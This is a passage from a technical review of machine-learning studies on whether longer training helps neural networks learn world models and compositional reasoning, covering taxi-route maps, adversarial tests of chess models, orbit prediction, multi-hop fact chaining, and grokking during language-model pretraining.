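The model learned legal moves and direction first, and its direction error had fallen to 25° by step 1,500. It learned precise location later, and its behaviour became more reliable at the same time. It seems to have first grouped junctions by their legal moves, then learned to tell apart the junctions within each group.

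So training did mend the model, but this was not grokking. Each step used about 65,000 tokens, so one pass over the 4.7 billion tokens of random walks should take roughly 72,000 steps. The model had made most of its progress by step 45,000, when it was still on its first pass and had no repeated examples to memorise. Later improvement was slower and showed no sudden jump at the checkpoints measured.

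The early grouping also survived. At step 10,000, 98% of junctions were closest to the average of their own legal-move group, and at the end of training 89% still were. Training refined the rough solution rather than replacing it, much as it did with Pythia's arithmetic heuristics.

Comparing finished models also gives weak evidence that longer training helps. The small random-walk models in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* made six passes over the data, because performance generally had not converged after one. The version trained with the ordinary objective avoided illegal moves on 96.7% of long rides, compared with 91.5% for the much larger model of Vafa and colleagues, which made one pass. Because the models differ in size, we can't attribute the whole gain to training time. The two models' compression scores were almost identical.

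*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained its models for 30 passes over Manhattan taxi routes to make sure they converged. Changing the training objective still improved compression at that point. But all the models had the same 30 passes, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training time.

### The stronger effect of the routes themselves

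The choice of training routes mattered far more than training time did in these comparisons. Using the same test, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably locate 99.6% of junctions in the random-walk model, but only 12.7% in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the model trained with delays. The latter two models had both learned a usable compass, but with detours at 75% of moves they completed only 0.0% and 0.2% of rides, respectively.

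The amount of training does not explain the gap. The model trained with delays had the same architecture as the large random-walk model and processed more tokens (about 8.4 billion, counting repeats, against 4.7 billion), though from fewer distinct routes. A likely reason is that a model trained on shortest routes rarely has to track its position after a strange turn, whereas random walks include such turns all the time.

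Despite the 12.7% figure, the shortest-path model does contain information about the taxi's position. In a separate experiment, a trained classifier read the position correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the averaging method. But edits based on the classifier had less effect on the model's next move, so the model probably wasn't using some of that information to choose moves.

Vafa and colleagues had found a similar contrast in Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. In both domains, models trained on skilled human or efficient behaviour learned less about the rules than models trained on random behaviour.

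Another experiment suggests that a model's map may settle early in training. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models received code numbers for the cities but not their coordinates. The models' internal arrangement of the cities was essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training, even though the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

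The arrangement depended on the task. Questions about distance produced thread-like shapes, while questions about angles produced something closer to a flat map. Models trained on two or three kinds of question developed more similar arrangements, even when they shared no kind of question. The network could not learn to decide whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but it learned easily when trained on any other task as well. Park also tracked training time, and changing the data had effects that longer training did not.

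Even a model with a good map may fail to share it across tasks. Park trained a model on all seven tasks, and a plain projection of its activity showed the layout of the world. He then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When most of the new examples taught distances to these cities, the model could not use the cities in the other tasks. Teaching it angles instead helped with all the tasks.

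### Chess models under attack

Chess allows a harsher test than detours, because an opponent can search for a model's weak points. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on records of games and called a model sound if it always chooses a legal move after a legal sequence of moves. A single legal sequence that leads the model to an illegal move therefore proves it unsound.

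Their strongest attacker plays White and always moves legally. It checks the model's possible replies to each move and picks the move that gives some illegal reply the highest probability. The researchers began 1,000 games from different openings in each model's training data. These are the results for models trained on random games with ordinary next-token prediction.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Games in which the attack succeeded | Games in which it forced an illegal move |
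|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 96.3% | 99.6% | 84.2% |
| 2 million | 99.1% | 99.9% | 69.5% |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 97.2% | 44.5% |

The attack also counts as successful if the model declares the game over too early, which accounts for most of the difference between the last two columns. More data roughly halved the illegal moves and helped the models withstand the attack for about 52 moves on average instead of 21, but it did not make them sound.

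The model trained on 16 million human games seemed much safer when games started from familiar openings, where the attacker succeeded less than 40% of the time. But when each side first made 30 random moves, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had learned to steer towards familiar, strategically sensible positions, where it rarely had to rely on the rules. Many models also failed suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data.

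Training models to report the contents of every square as well as the next move did not help either. Models trained this way on 10 million random games reported the board almost perfectly, but the attack still succeeded in 97.6% of games. Another attack aimed to confuse the reported board. When it produced an illegal move, that move was also illegal on the model's own reported board 95% of the time.

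This looks like the opposite of the taxi result, where edits to the internal position changed the model's behaviour, but the methods differ. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer and compared how the two training objectives affected it, without editing it. In the taxi model, position edits worked best at layer 11 of 48, long before the final prediction. A chess model might also use a board in its earlier layers without this showing in the last layer.

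All the chess models made three passes over their data, so a model with 20 times as many games also trained for about 20 times as many steps. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more games from the effect of longer training. Nobody in this study continued training on a fixed set of games to see whether the illegal moves would disappear.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well without using the explanation its designers had in mind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets around a sun. It predicted the paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, which makes the force between two bodies proportional to

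m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

The researchers gave the trained model a small new task to see how it generalised. If a model organises its knowledge around states, it should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state, on any new task that depends only on the state. For the orbits, the researchers trained the model further on a small set of examples to predict forces. Its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them did not resemble Newton's. The model also seemed to follow different laws for different parts of the data.

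The same method showed that Othello models tended to treat positions with the same legal next moves alike. Vafa and colleagues see this as a substitute for a world model. Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency alongside a map in the taxi model, so the tendency alone doesn't prove that a map is missing. In the taxi model, it limits the damage when the model loses track of its location.

The orbit results come from already trained models, so they don't show whether longer training would have produced Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give reasons to think the problem was the set-up rather than too little training. They identify three features of the set-up that made the law harder to learn, and change each of them.

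They begin with how the model received positions. The original set-up divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing told the model that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It had to learn this from the data, and it did so only roughly. Without accurate positions it could not work out distances, let alone forces. In a simpler test with waves, the error in the learned layout followed

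1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

where R² measures how well the layout matches the true one (1 is perfect), D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the data cuts the error by a factor of about 2.2, and halving the number of bins cuts it by about 2.5. Using plain numbers for the coordinates avoids the problem entirely.

With plain numbers, though, small errors built up as the model fed its own predictions back in, and the predicted planet could end up in the sun or fly off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With both changes, the model predicted orbits better than the version with bins at every amount of data they tried, but it still had not learned Newton's law.

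The last change was to limit how far back the model could look. Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration from its current position, so the next position follows approximately from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

where r is the position, Δt is the time between positions and a is the acceleration. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where gravity gives it an acceleration of 1 towards the sun. If Δt is 0.2 and the last two positions are (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0), the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

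A linear readout recovered the force from the model's activity almost perfectly when the model could see only two positions, with an R² of 0.999, but the R² fell to about 0.9 when it could see 100. The model that saw 100 positions had instead learned the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, which a readout recovered with an R² of 0.998. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model, after Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses before Newton explained why.

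These readouts show that the information is present, but they don't show that the model would apply Newton's law to a new task. The Keplerian solution is coherent, because an ellipse exactly describes the path of one planet around a fixed sun, though it would no longer do so if a second heavy body came near.

Liu and colleagues tracked the learned layout of positions during training, over 20,000 steps in the wave test. With little data, the layout improved at first, then got worse as the network overfitted. It did not recover within those steps, but grokking can take far longer. A summary of *From Kepler to Newton* attributes the improvement to built-in assumptions rather than to more data or larger models, but more data also improved the layout of the bins.

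The long-context model also predicted future positions more accurately than the one that had learned forces, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. With 100 positions, the training objective therefore favours the ellipse, and longer training on that objective does not push the model towards using forces.

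## When longer training does nothing: the part played by the objective and the facts supplied

The orbit models learned forces or ellipses depending on how much of the past they were given. That experiment changed the models' input, so it doesn't show how much depends on the objective alone. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, trained networks on identical paths through small artificial worlds and changed only whether the networks were shown the states along the way.

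### Left undoes right

The simplest example has four states, numbered 0 to 3 and arranged in a circle, like the four directions a person can face. The action R (turn right) adds 1 to the state and L (turn left) subtracts 1, wrapping around at the ends. Suppose the training data contain seven of the eight possible transitions, leaving out R from state 1.

The other seven transitions don't determine the missing one by themselves. A network that stores them as a table could put any state in the empty cell and still fit its data perfectly. But if left and right always undo each other, R must lead from 1 back to 2, because L leads from 2 to 1.

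Detkov and Thomson call this kind of rule a constraint. It states that two sequences of actions lead to the same place from every state. The taxi models must satisfy similar equalities to be coherent. For example, "east, east, west" has to end where "east" does.

The worlds in the main experiments had 1,024 states. In the version with L and R, L was a random one-to-one rearrangement of the states, so a state's number did not indicate where an action would lead. The networks trained on 95% of the transitions, and each of the remaining 5% could be deduced from the training transitions and the constraint. Other worlds had different constraints. In a commutative world, the order of two actions makes no difference. In a composition world, one action has the same effect as two others in a row, just as "grandparent" means "parent of a parent". In a periodic world, repeating an action a fixed number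 of times returns to the starting state.

### The same paths, with and without the states between

Each training example was a path, usually of two actions. One such path starts at 3 and turns left twice, passing through 2 to reach 1.

| | Input for the first prediction | Input for the second prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state training | 3, L | 3, L, 2, L | 2, then 1 |
| Compositional training | 3, L | 3, L, L | 2, then 1 |

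In next-state training, the second prediction requires only the entry for "L from 2", because the 2 is in the input. In compositional training, the network has to compute the 2 before applying L to it.

The paths also contain evidence for the constraint. In training, "left, right" appears from three of the four states and returns to the starting state; from state 2, it would use the missing transition. A network given the intermediate states can predict both steps of such a path without relating the two actions. A network not given those states can simplify its task by learning that the actions cancel. This is a likely explanation of Detkov and Thomson's results, but it isn't established because they did not examine the networks' internals.

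With next-state training, transformers learned every training transition in the world with L and R but stayed at chance on the unseen ones. The team widened the network from 64 to 320 units, enlarged the world from 1,024 to 8,192 states, and trained for up to 300,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen transitions never averaged more than 0.4%. The largest network reached 97% on the largest world after 150,000 steps of compositional training.

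The same contrast appeared in recurrent networks and in state-space models, which also carry a state from step to step. Compositional training on two-action paths reached 96% on unseen transitions, averaged over all the designs and over the inverse, commutative and composition worlds. Next-state training succeeded only in a world where two actions were identical. In the other worlds, 64% of its errors gave the state that a different action would have led to from the same starting state, as if the two actions were identical, although the training data contradicted this at almost every state.

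Compositional training also produced a delay like that of grokking. In the world with L and R, transformers knew all the training transitions after 1,200 steps but took 16,000 to get half of the unseen ones right. Next-state training might still succeed with a longer run, since the best-known grokking run took close to a million steps. But after 300,000 steps, nearly 20 times as many as compositional training needed to reach 50%, its accuracy on unseen transitions had not begun to rise.

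The number of examples of the constraint also mattered. In the composition world, compositional training reached only 2% when 31 training transitions illustrated the constraint, 24% with 256 and 93% with 922.

### Rules that neither objective taught

Networks failed to learn periodicity under either objective. The team tried actions that return to the start after three, four or five repetitions, with training paths of one to eight actions. Every network fitted its training data but stayed at chance on the rest, even when the paths were long enough to contain a whole loop. In the four-state world, the rule "four right turns return to the start" would also determine the missing transition, because the other three right turns are known. Given these results, a network would probably infer that transition from the inverse rule, but probably not from the periodic one.

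Accuracy also fell when the rules held only loosely. If every parent has exactly one child, "parent" and "child" are true inverses, and compositional training reached 99% accuracy. When each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, accuracy fell to 63%. At a 75% chance or above, it was 3% or less.

Compositional training also helped on richer data. Detkov and Thomson trained transformers on images from a simulated building, where an agent could step left, right, forward or back. On unseen transitions that followed from the commutative rule, compositional training raised accuracy from 51% to 93%. By comparison, simply predicting that the picture would shift scored 44%.

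They also fine-tuned language models of up to 4 billion parameters on family relations between 512 renamed people. Models trained on sentences that named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera") scored about 1% on held-out relations. Models trained on sentences that left that person out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera") scored 73% on grandparents and 45% on a relation with a true inverse. The grandparent result is partly due to a shortcut, because the sentence about Dana nearly states the held-out fact. When the team removed such shortcuts from the artificial composition world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, still far above the zero from next-state training.

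### Proof depth

Some missing facts follow directly from the training data, while others follow only after the network has inferred another missing fact. Detkov and Thomson measure this with proof depth, the smallest number of rounds of inference needed to derive a transition.

Suppose that the actions F (forward) and R (right) lead to the same place in either order. The training data show that F leads from 1 to 0, and that R leads from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. Starting at 1, "forward, right" ends at 2, so "right, forward" must end there too. F must therefore lead from 3 to 2, and this inferred fact has depth 1. If the data also show that R leads from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 5, the same argument starting at 3 proves that F leads from 5 to 4. This second fact has depth 2 because its proof uses the first inferred fact, unless another proof gives it a lower depth.

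The results so far all concern facts of depth 1. To test deeper ones, the team built commutative worlds with missing transitions spread over depths 1 to 8 and trained transformers compositionally for 1.5 million steps.

| Proof depth | Accuracy, trained on two-action paths | Steps to half of final accuracy, trained on four-action paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 26,000 |
| 2 | 49% | 50,000 |
| 3 | 15% | 102,000 |
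| 4 | 5% | 236,000 |

With two-action paths, accuracy from depth 5 onwards was no better than chance. The networks learned the depths in order, and over the first four, each took about twice as long as the one before. They then learned depths 5 to 8 almost together, at around 370,000 steps.

The order suggests that the networks build new inferences on earlier ones. To test this, the team checked, for every missing transition that a network got right, whether it also got right the missing transitions needed to prove it. The network got one of them wrong in only 3% of cases. When the team shuffled the transitions within each depth, which keeps the timing but breaks the logical links, the figure was 11%.

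Lengthening the paths extended these inferences further than training for longer did. Accuracy at depth 2 rose from 49% to about 92% with three-action paths and to 95% with four-action paths. Even then, accuracy on the deepest facts levelled off at roughly 20%. A network can therefore apply a learned rule almost perfectly to facts one step away and still get most of its remote consequences wrong.

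### Two reasoning tasks, one of which never generalises

Language models have similar trouble combining facts. A model may correctly state that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono, yet fail to name the wife of the performer of "Imagine" unless it writes out the intermediate step. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied whether long training would fix this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*.

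The team invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 atomic facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation. An inferred fact chains two atomic facts together. The network trained on all the atomic facts, but the inferred facts in its training data used only 95% of them. The team could then test the network on new combinations of facts it had already seen in other combinations, and on combinations of facts from the other 5%, which it had seen only on their own.

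An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, it answered at most 9.2% of the first kind of question correctly. Over roughly 50 times as many steps, it grokked these questions and answered almost all of them correctly. It answered none of the second kind correctly, even after 2 million steps.

The result was different for a comparison task, in which the atomic facts gave attributes of entities, such as their ages, and the network had to judge which of two entities had the higher value. After long training, it answered both kinds of question, including those about entities it had never seen compared.

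Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the network stores its facts. To answer the question about "Imagine", the lower layers look up the performer, and the upper layers then look up that person's wife. Information only passes upwards, so the upper layers can't use the facts stored in the lower ones and need their own copies. Training creates a copy only for facts that serve as the second step of some training question. If "Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono" appeared only by itself, the upper layers never stored it. In a comparison, the lower layers can look up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only compare them. One copy of each fact is enough, so facts that appeared only by themselves work as well as any others.

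### The ratio of inferred facts to atomic ones

The team also found that the speed of grokking depended on the ratio of inferred to atomic facts in training. The main run used 273,600 inferred facts, or 7.2 for every atomic fact that the questions could use. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data, so generalisation was hardly delayed. Enlarging the whole dataset at a fixed ratio had no comparable effect.

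Wang and colleagues explain this by circuit efficiency. A network that memorises everything has to store 40,000 atomic and 273,600 inferred facts, while the general circuit needs at most two copies of the atomic facts, or 80,000. Raising the ratio to 18 increases the memorising network's total to 724,000 facts and leaves the general circuit's at 80,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so neither circuit gains an advantage.

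This finding is compatible with the idea of a critical dataset size, although they present it as a correction. The general solution here must store facts, unlike the rule for modular addition, so more data helps only if the number of questions grows faster than the number of facts.

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, applied this to a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, which had only about one inferred fact for every two atomic ones. Training on the original data produced no late improvement. They then used a language model to write more facts and questions, which raised the ratio of inferred to atomic facts to 8 for comparisons and 6.25 for chained facts. In the best of three runs, accuracy on comparisons between facts never used in training questions rose from 59% to 96%. For chained facts, the network scored 93% on new combinations of familiar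 facts, but accuracy on facts never used in training questions rose only from 3% to 7%, so more questions of the usual kind don't overcome the storage problem.

### Supplying the missing role

Later experiments narrowed down what the training data have to contain. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested questions that combine a fact that had always appeared alone in training with a familiar fact that had also appeared in combinations. When the first fact was the one that had always appeared alone, the network eventually learned to answer, though later than it learned combinations of familiar facts. When the second fact was the one that had always appeared alone, it never did. The researchers then took facts that were part of ordinary training questions and removed them only from the second position. The network failed on new questions that needed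 those facts there, even though it still used them in the first position.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a much smaller addition that helps. Their networks trained only on single facts, such as "a leads to b" and "b leads to c", and failed when asked to get from a to c. This training doesn't require a network to connect b as an answer with b as a question. They added examples in which the network sees b and has to answer b. With these, networks of several designs answered nearly all the two-step questions in the simplest version of the task.

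The models seem to link a to c without taking two steps. In a one-layer model, each input adds its own set of scores to the possible answers. Input b gives high scores to c and, because of the added examples, to b itself. Input a gives a high score to b. Gradient descent favours a low-rank table of scores, in which rows resemble one another, so the row for a becomes more like the row for b and gains a high score for c as well. This direct link from a to c weakened as the task became more complicated. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations per starting entity rose from one to nine.

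### Reusing the same layers

If the trouble is that upper layers can't use facts stored in lower ones, a network that applies the same layers repeatedly should avoid it. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained such looped transformers on a dataset matching Wang and colleagues' in size and design. An ordinary eight-layer transformer again failed on facts it had never seen combined, however long it trained. A four-layer network applied twice, which uses the same amount of computation, learned to combine them.

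The looped networks still needed long training, though. They first memorised, then generalised to new combinations of familiar facts, and only then learned to combine the other facts. A network that made four passes through its layers had fitted its training data by around epoch 100 but needed about 2,000 epochs to complete the last stage. With two passes, it needed about 7,000.

Looping also let a network trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 facts handle chains of 19 if it made more passes when answering. Too many passes made its answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking.

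Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the comparison with each kind of question kept separate.

| Facts that had appeared only alone | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | learned after a delay | 100% |
| The first | partly learned, later still | 97% |
| The second | near chance throughout | 97% |
| Both | near chance throughout | 84% |

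Scores on the hardest case varied with the network's design and the data. A looped network built like Llama, a more recent family of models, scored 54%. On sentences about real facts from the Wikidata database, the two designs scored 66% and 62%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether a looped network uses the same representation for an entity it infers as for one it reads in the input. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.81, compared with about 0 in the ordinary transformer. If a looped network can use a fact about an entity in the input, it should then also be able to use that fact when it has inferred the entity.

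A late jump in accuracy may be weak evidence about how a network reasons. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a study of transformers that share parameters between layers, found that networks took the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before and after grokking. It describes grokking as fitting memorised facts into a structure that already exists, and reports that a network can form a general circuit without grokking.

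### Predicting the next internal state

Next-latent prediction, the extra objective described earlier, doesn't change the transformer's design. A small second network, g, takes the transformer's internal state after t tokens, h_t, and the next token, x_{t+1}, and predicts the transformer's next state, h_{t+1}. The added loss measures how far the prediction g(h_t, x_{t+1}) is from the actual h_{t+1}.

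*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proves that if a model minimises both losses perfectly, h_t becomes a belief state, a summary that predicts the future as well as the full history does. This follows because h_t is enough to predict the next token, h_t and that token are enough to produce h_{t+1}, and so on to the end of the sequence. Ordinary training does not guarantee a belief state, because attention can look up any earlier token, so the model does not have to gather everything into one state.

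A path-finding puzzle shows the practical difference. The network receives the links of a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre, and has to write the path from the centre to the tip of a given arm. During ordinary training, the network is also given the earlier nodes of the correct path. Once the path has entered an arm, it can find each later node by looking up the next link, so it can fit most of the path without learning to plan the first step. Models trained only to predict the next token struggle with this puzzle, while models trained with next-latent prediction solved nearly all cases for all three graph shapes tested.

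Beckmann and colleagues compared two small taxi models of the same size, each trained for six passes over the random walks. Their probes recovered 81.9% of streets from the internal activity of the model with ordinary training, and 94.8% from the one trained with next-latent prediction. In a separate run with ordinary training, going from 110,000 to 300,000 steps raised street recovery by only about three percentage points.

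Another test by Beckmann and colleagues conflicts with their probe results. They inserted a junction's representation into each model, supplied a move, and checked whether the representation of the correct next junction was among the five that grew most. It was for 39.7% of streets in the ordinary model and 17.5% in the other. They trust the probes more, partly because insertion-test scores also fell during ordinary training while the model's navigation improved.

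The gains in behaviour are smaller and less certain. The developers of next-latent prediction reported that the share of rides completed despite detours rose from 85% to 95%, but a model trained to predict several tokens ahead also reached 95%. When Beckmann and colleagues tested the released models, the figures were 77.5% and 78.5%. Compression rose from 0.65 to 0.71 in the developers' tests and from 0.52 to 0.56 in Beckmann and colleagues' tests. For language models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%.

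### When patience is enough

Longer training can help if the general solution is more efficient for the network than storing each answer separately, and if that solution also covers the missing cases. Comparing facts meets both conditions, but chaining facts in an ordinary transformer meets only the first. The network still groks, but the circuit it learns can't access facts that were never used as a second step in training. Overcoming this limit requires training data that use those facts as second steps, or a network that reuses its layers, rather than more training steps.

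Next-state training probably doesn't meet the first condition. The network could in principle store only one of the two tables by treating R as the reverse of L, but it would then have to search that table backwards, which the objective never rewards. Hiding the intermediate states changes what the objective rewards without adding any data.

Premise 4 therefore depends on details that a loss curve doesn't reveal. The taxi models have a better chance of learning a map than the next-state results might suggest, because their training routes leave out the junctions along the way. Next-token prediction on such routes requires a model to infer its current location, much as compositional training does. This may be why the random-walk model formed a mostly accurate map without any special objective. Text is less consistent, since it sometimes names the person who links two facts and sometimes leaves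 the reader to work out who it is.

Developers can test for this before a longer run by holding out facts that follow from the remaining data, then training small models on that data with different objectives. In the world with L and R, 16,000 steps were enough to show that compositional training was working.

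## Whether language models grok during pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before developers fine-tune it for particular uses. It differs from the laboratory experiments in ways that could prevent grokking or make it hard to detect.

The biggest difference between pretraining and the training of networks that grok is repetition. Networks that grok often see the same examples thousands of times, whereas most pretraining assumes a single pass over a large collection of web text, according to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026). A model that sees each document once gains less from memorising it, though common phrases and facts still recur.

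The training loss also never gets near zero, because most sentences could continue in several ways. The loss therefore keeps changing the weights, whereas in modular addition there is a long period when weight decay drives most of the change. A language model learns many skills at once, and its developers may stop training long before a slow transition is complete.

It is therefore unclear what should count as grokking in pretraining. A study might show a delay between a model getting some examples right and getting related ones right, a change in its internal mechanism, or the replacement of an old mechanism by a new one. Studies of modular addition found all three. For language models, there is good evidence that mechanisms change, weaker evidence of a delay, and almost none that old mechanisms disappear.

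### How a smooth loss can hide sudden changes

Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills at different times, each within a few steps, and each lowers the average loss by 0.002. Together they lower it by 2, and the loss curve looks smooth even though the model learned every skill suddenly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes by tracking the loss on each token separately. Predicting one token can depend on several skills, so they also estimated how much of each change in loss came from movement along particular directions in weight space. They then grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

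They tested the method on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers, where carrying a 1 is a separate skill. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves produced no group with more than about 51% carries, while the new method produced one with 97%. About 36% of the new groups also changed suddenly after the overall loss had levelled off, but none of the ordinary groups did. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups for particular grammatical constructions.

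These sudden changes occur in the part of the loss linked to one direction, while the full loss on the same tokens may still fall smoothly. They show that learning has sudden steps that the full loss can hide, but not that the model began to generalise late. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that performance can also change abruptly, as it did on phrases in one version of the language model BERT while the loss on held-out text fell gradually.

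### Familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones

The most direct test for a delay comes from Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, and tested them every 100 steps on sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

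Pretraining has no ready-made test set for grammar, so the team searched the training text for the phrase that determines which sentence in each pair is grammatical, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either version appeared, they counted the pair as seen. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on seen pairs 100 to 900 steps before unseen ones. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays.

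However, the models had not fitted their training data. Their training loss was still 4.00 at the last step, which means they typically gave the correct token a probability of about 2%. The team started with 67 sets of sentence pairs and kept only those where a delay would be measurable, so the result doesn't show how common delays are. One further set passed these filters but showed no delay.

Word frequency could also explain the delay more simply. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and random splits do not control for this. A phrase also counted as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so a model may have got some "seen" pairs right before it was trained on their phrases.

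The models' attention changed over the same period. For pairs like the one about Raymond, one attention unit came to attend much more strongly from the noun back to "this", the word that determines whether the noun should be singular. This supports the idea that the mechanism changed, but the team did not test whether the model had previously used a different one.

### Expert pathways in a larger model

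In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The team examined ten checkpoints, using 10,000 training texts each from mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

They counted a text as memorised once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They grouped the training texts by when the model memorised them and the test questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, then paired groups with similar content. In the four pairs they present from mathematics, test accuracy rose well after the training loss had settled, and the delay was longer for texts memorised later. They call this local grokking, and they found no moment at which the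 model as a whole grokked.

"Memorised" has a weak meaning here. The team set the thresholds so that 20 to 25% of the texts qualified as memorised by the end. For chemistry they tried thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0, equivalent to a typical probability of only 14 to 22% for the correct token. They also acknowledge that in a single pass the loss on a text can settle before the model has seen it, which earlier work might have called generalisation. The sudden rise in accuracy also comes partly from how the questions were sorted. Grouping questions by when a model starts to answer them correctly makes each group's accuracy jump at about that time.

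Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint for three passes over a set of instructions before testing it, because the raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly. Muckatira and colleagues object that the pattern may therefore not come from pretraining alone. Li and colleagues got almost the same correlations in one field when they doubled a setting that controls how much fine-tuning can change the model, but they still fine-tuned every checkpoint.

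Their internal measurements are less open to this objection, because they concern how the model processes its training texts. The researchers listed the experts that each text used in each layer, and measured the distance between two texts as the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other. For example, the lists 3, 5, 2 and 3, 4, 2 are one edit apart. After the model had memorised a group of texts, the distances between them kept falling, although the loss barely changed. Distances between mathematics texts and code texts showed no such trend.

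The model was therefore still reorganising its computation, and it came to use more of the same computation for texts on similar subjects. The average distance had a strong negative correlation with benchmark accuracy, between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four fields. But these correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, in a period when accuracy was already rising, so any quantity that changed steadily would correlate with it. The model could also share experts across texts whether it was using a general algorithm or a common set of heuristics.

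### The sudden appearance of induction heads

Induction heads are the clearest case of a mechanism that forms suddenly during pretraining. These attention heads let a model continue a repeated pattern, the ability that Howe forecast. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that they also play a major part in how large models learn from examples in a prompt.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict when they appear:

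U = 573,800 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps, B the number of sequences per step, and C the sequence length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens, which is less than 5% of the billion tokens used to train the models. The number of parameters made no significant difference.

No induction heads formed when sequences were 16 tokens or shorter, since short sequences rarely contain a repeated pair of tokens. Reducing the share of sequences with such repetitions produced weaker heads.

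These models made only one pass over their data, so a model's mechanism can change suddenly without repeated examples. But the change comes early, rather than long after the model has fitted its data, so it isn't grokking in the original sense.

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) argues that a more demanding form of copying does develop by grokking. The researchers trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens. In their test, the model reads 50 strings of random tokens, then sees the start of one again and must reproduce its ending. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but accuracy on the test stayed low until 10 billion and jumped at 15 billion.

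The team concedes that the training loss does not saturate as it does in classic grokking, because it can keep falling as other skills improve. Instead, they cite a measure of how well the model uses earlier text, which had stabilised after about 1.9 billion tokens. But ordinary text rarely requires copying long random strings, so the late jump may mean that an existing skill became strong enough for unusual inputs, rather than that copying replaced a memorised solution.

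### Whether the old mechanism disappears

None of these studies shows a language model removing an old mechanism, and one recent result suggests that old mechanisms can persist for trillions of tokens of training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts in which a superficial pattern conflicts with the real task. In one prompt, the answers to three sums happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction.

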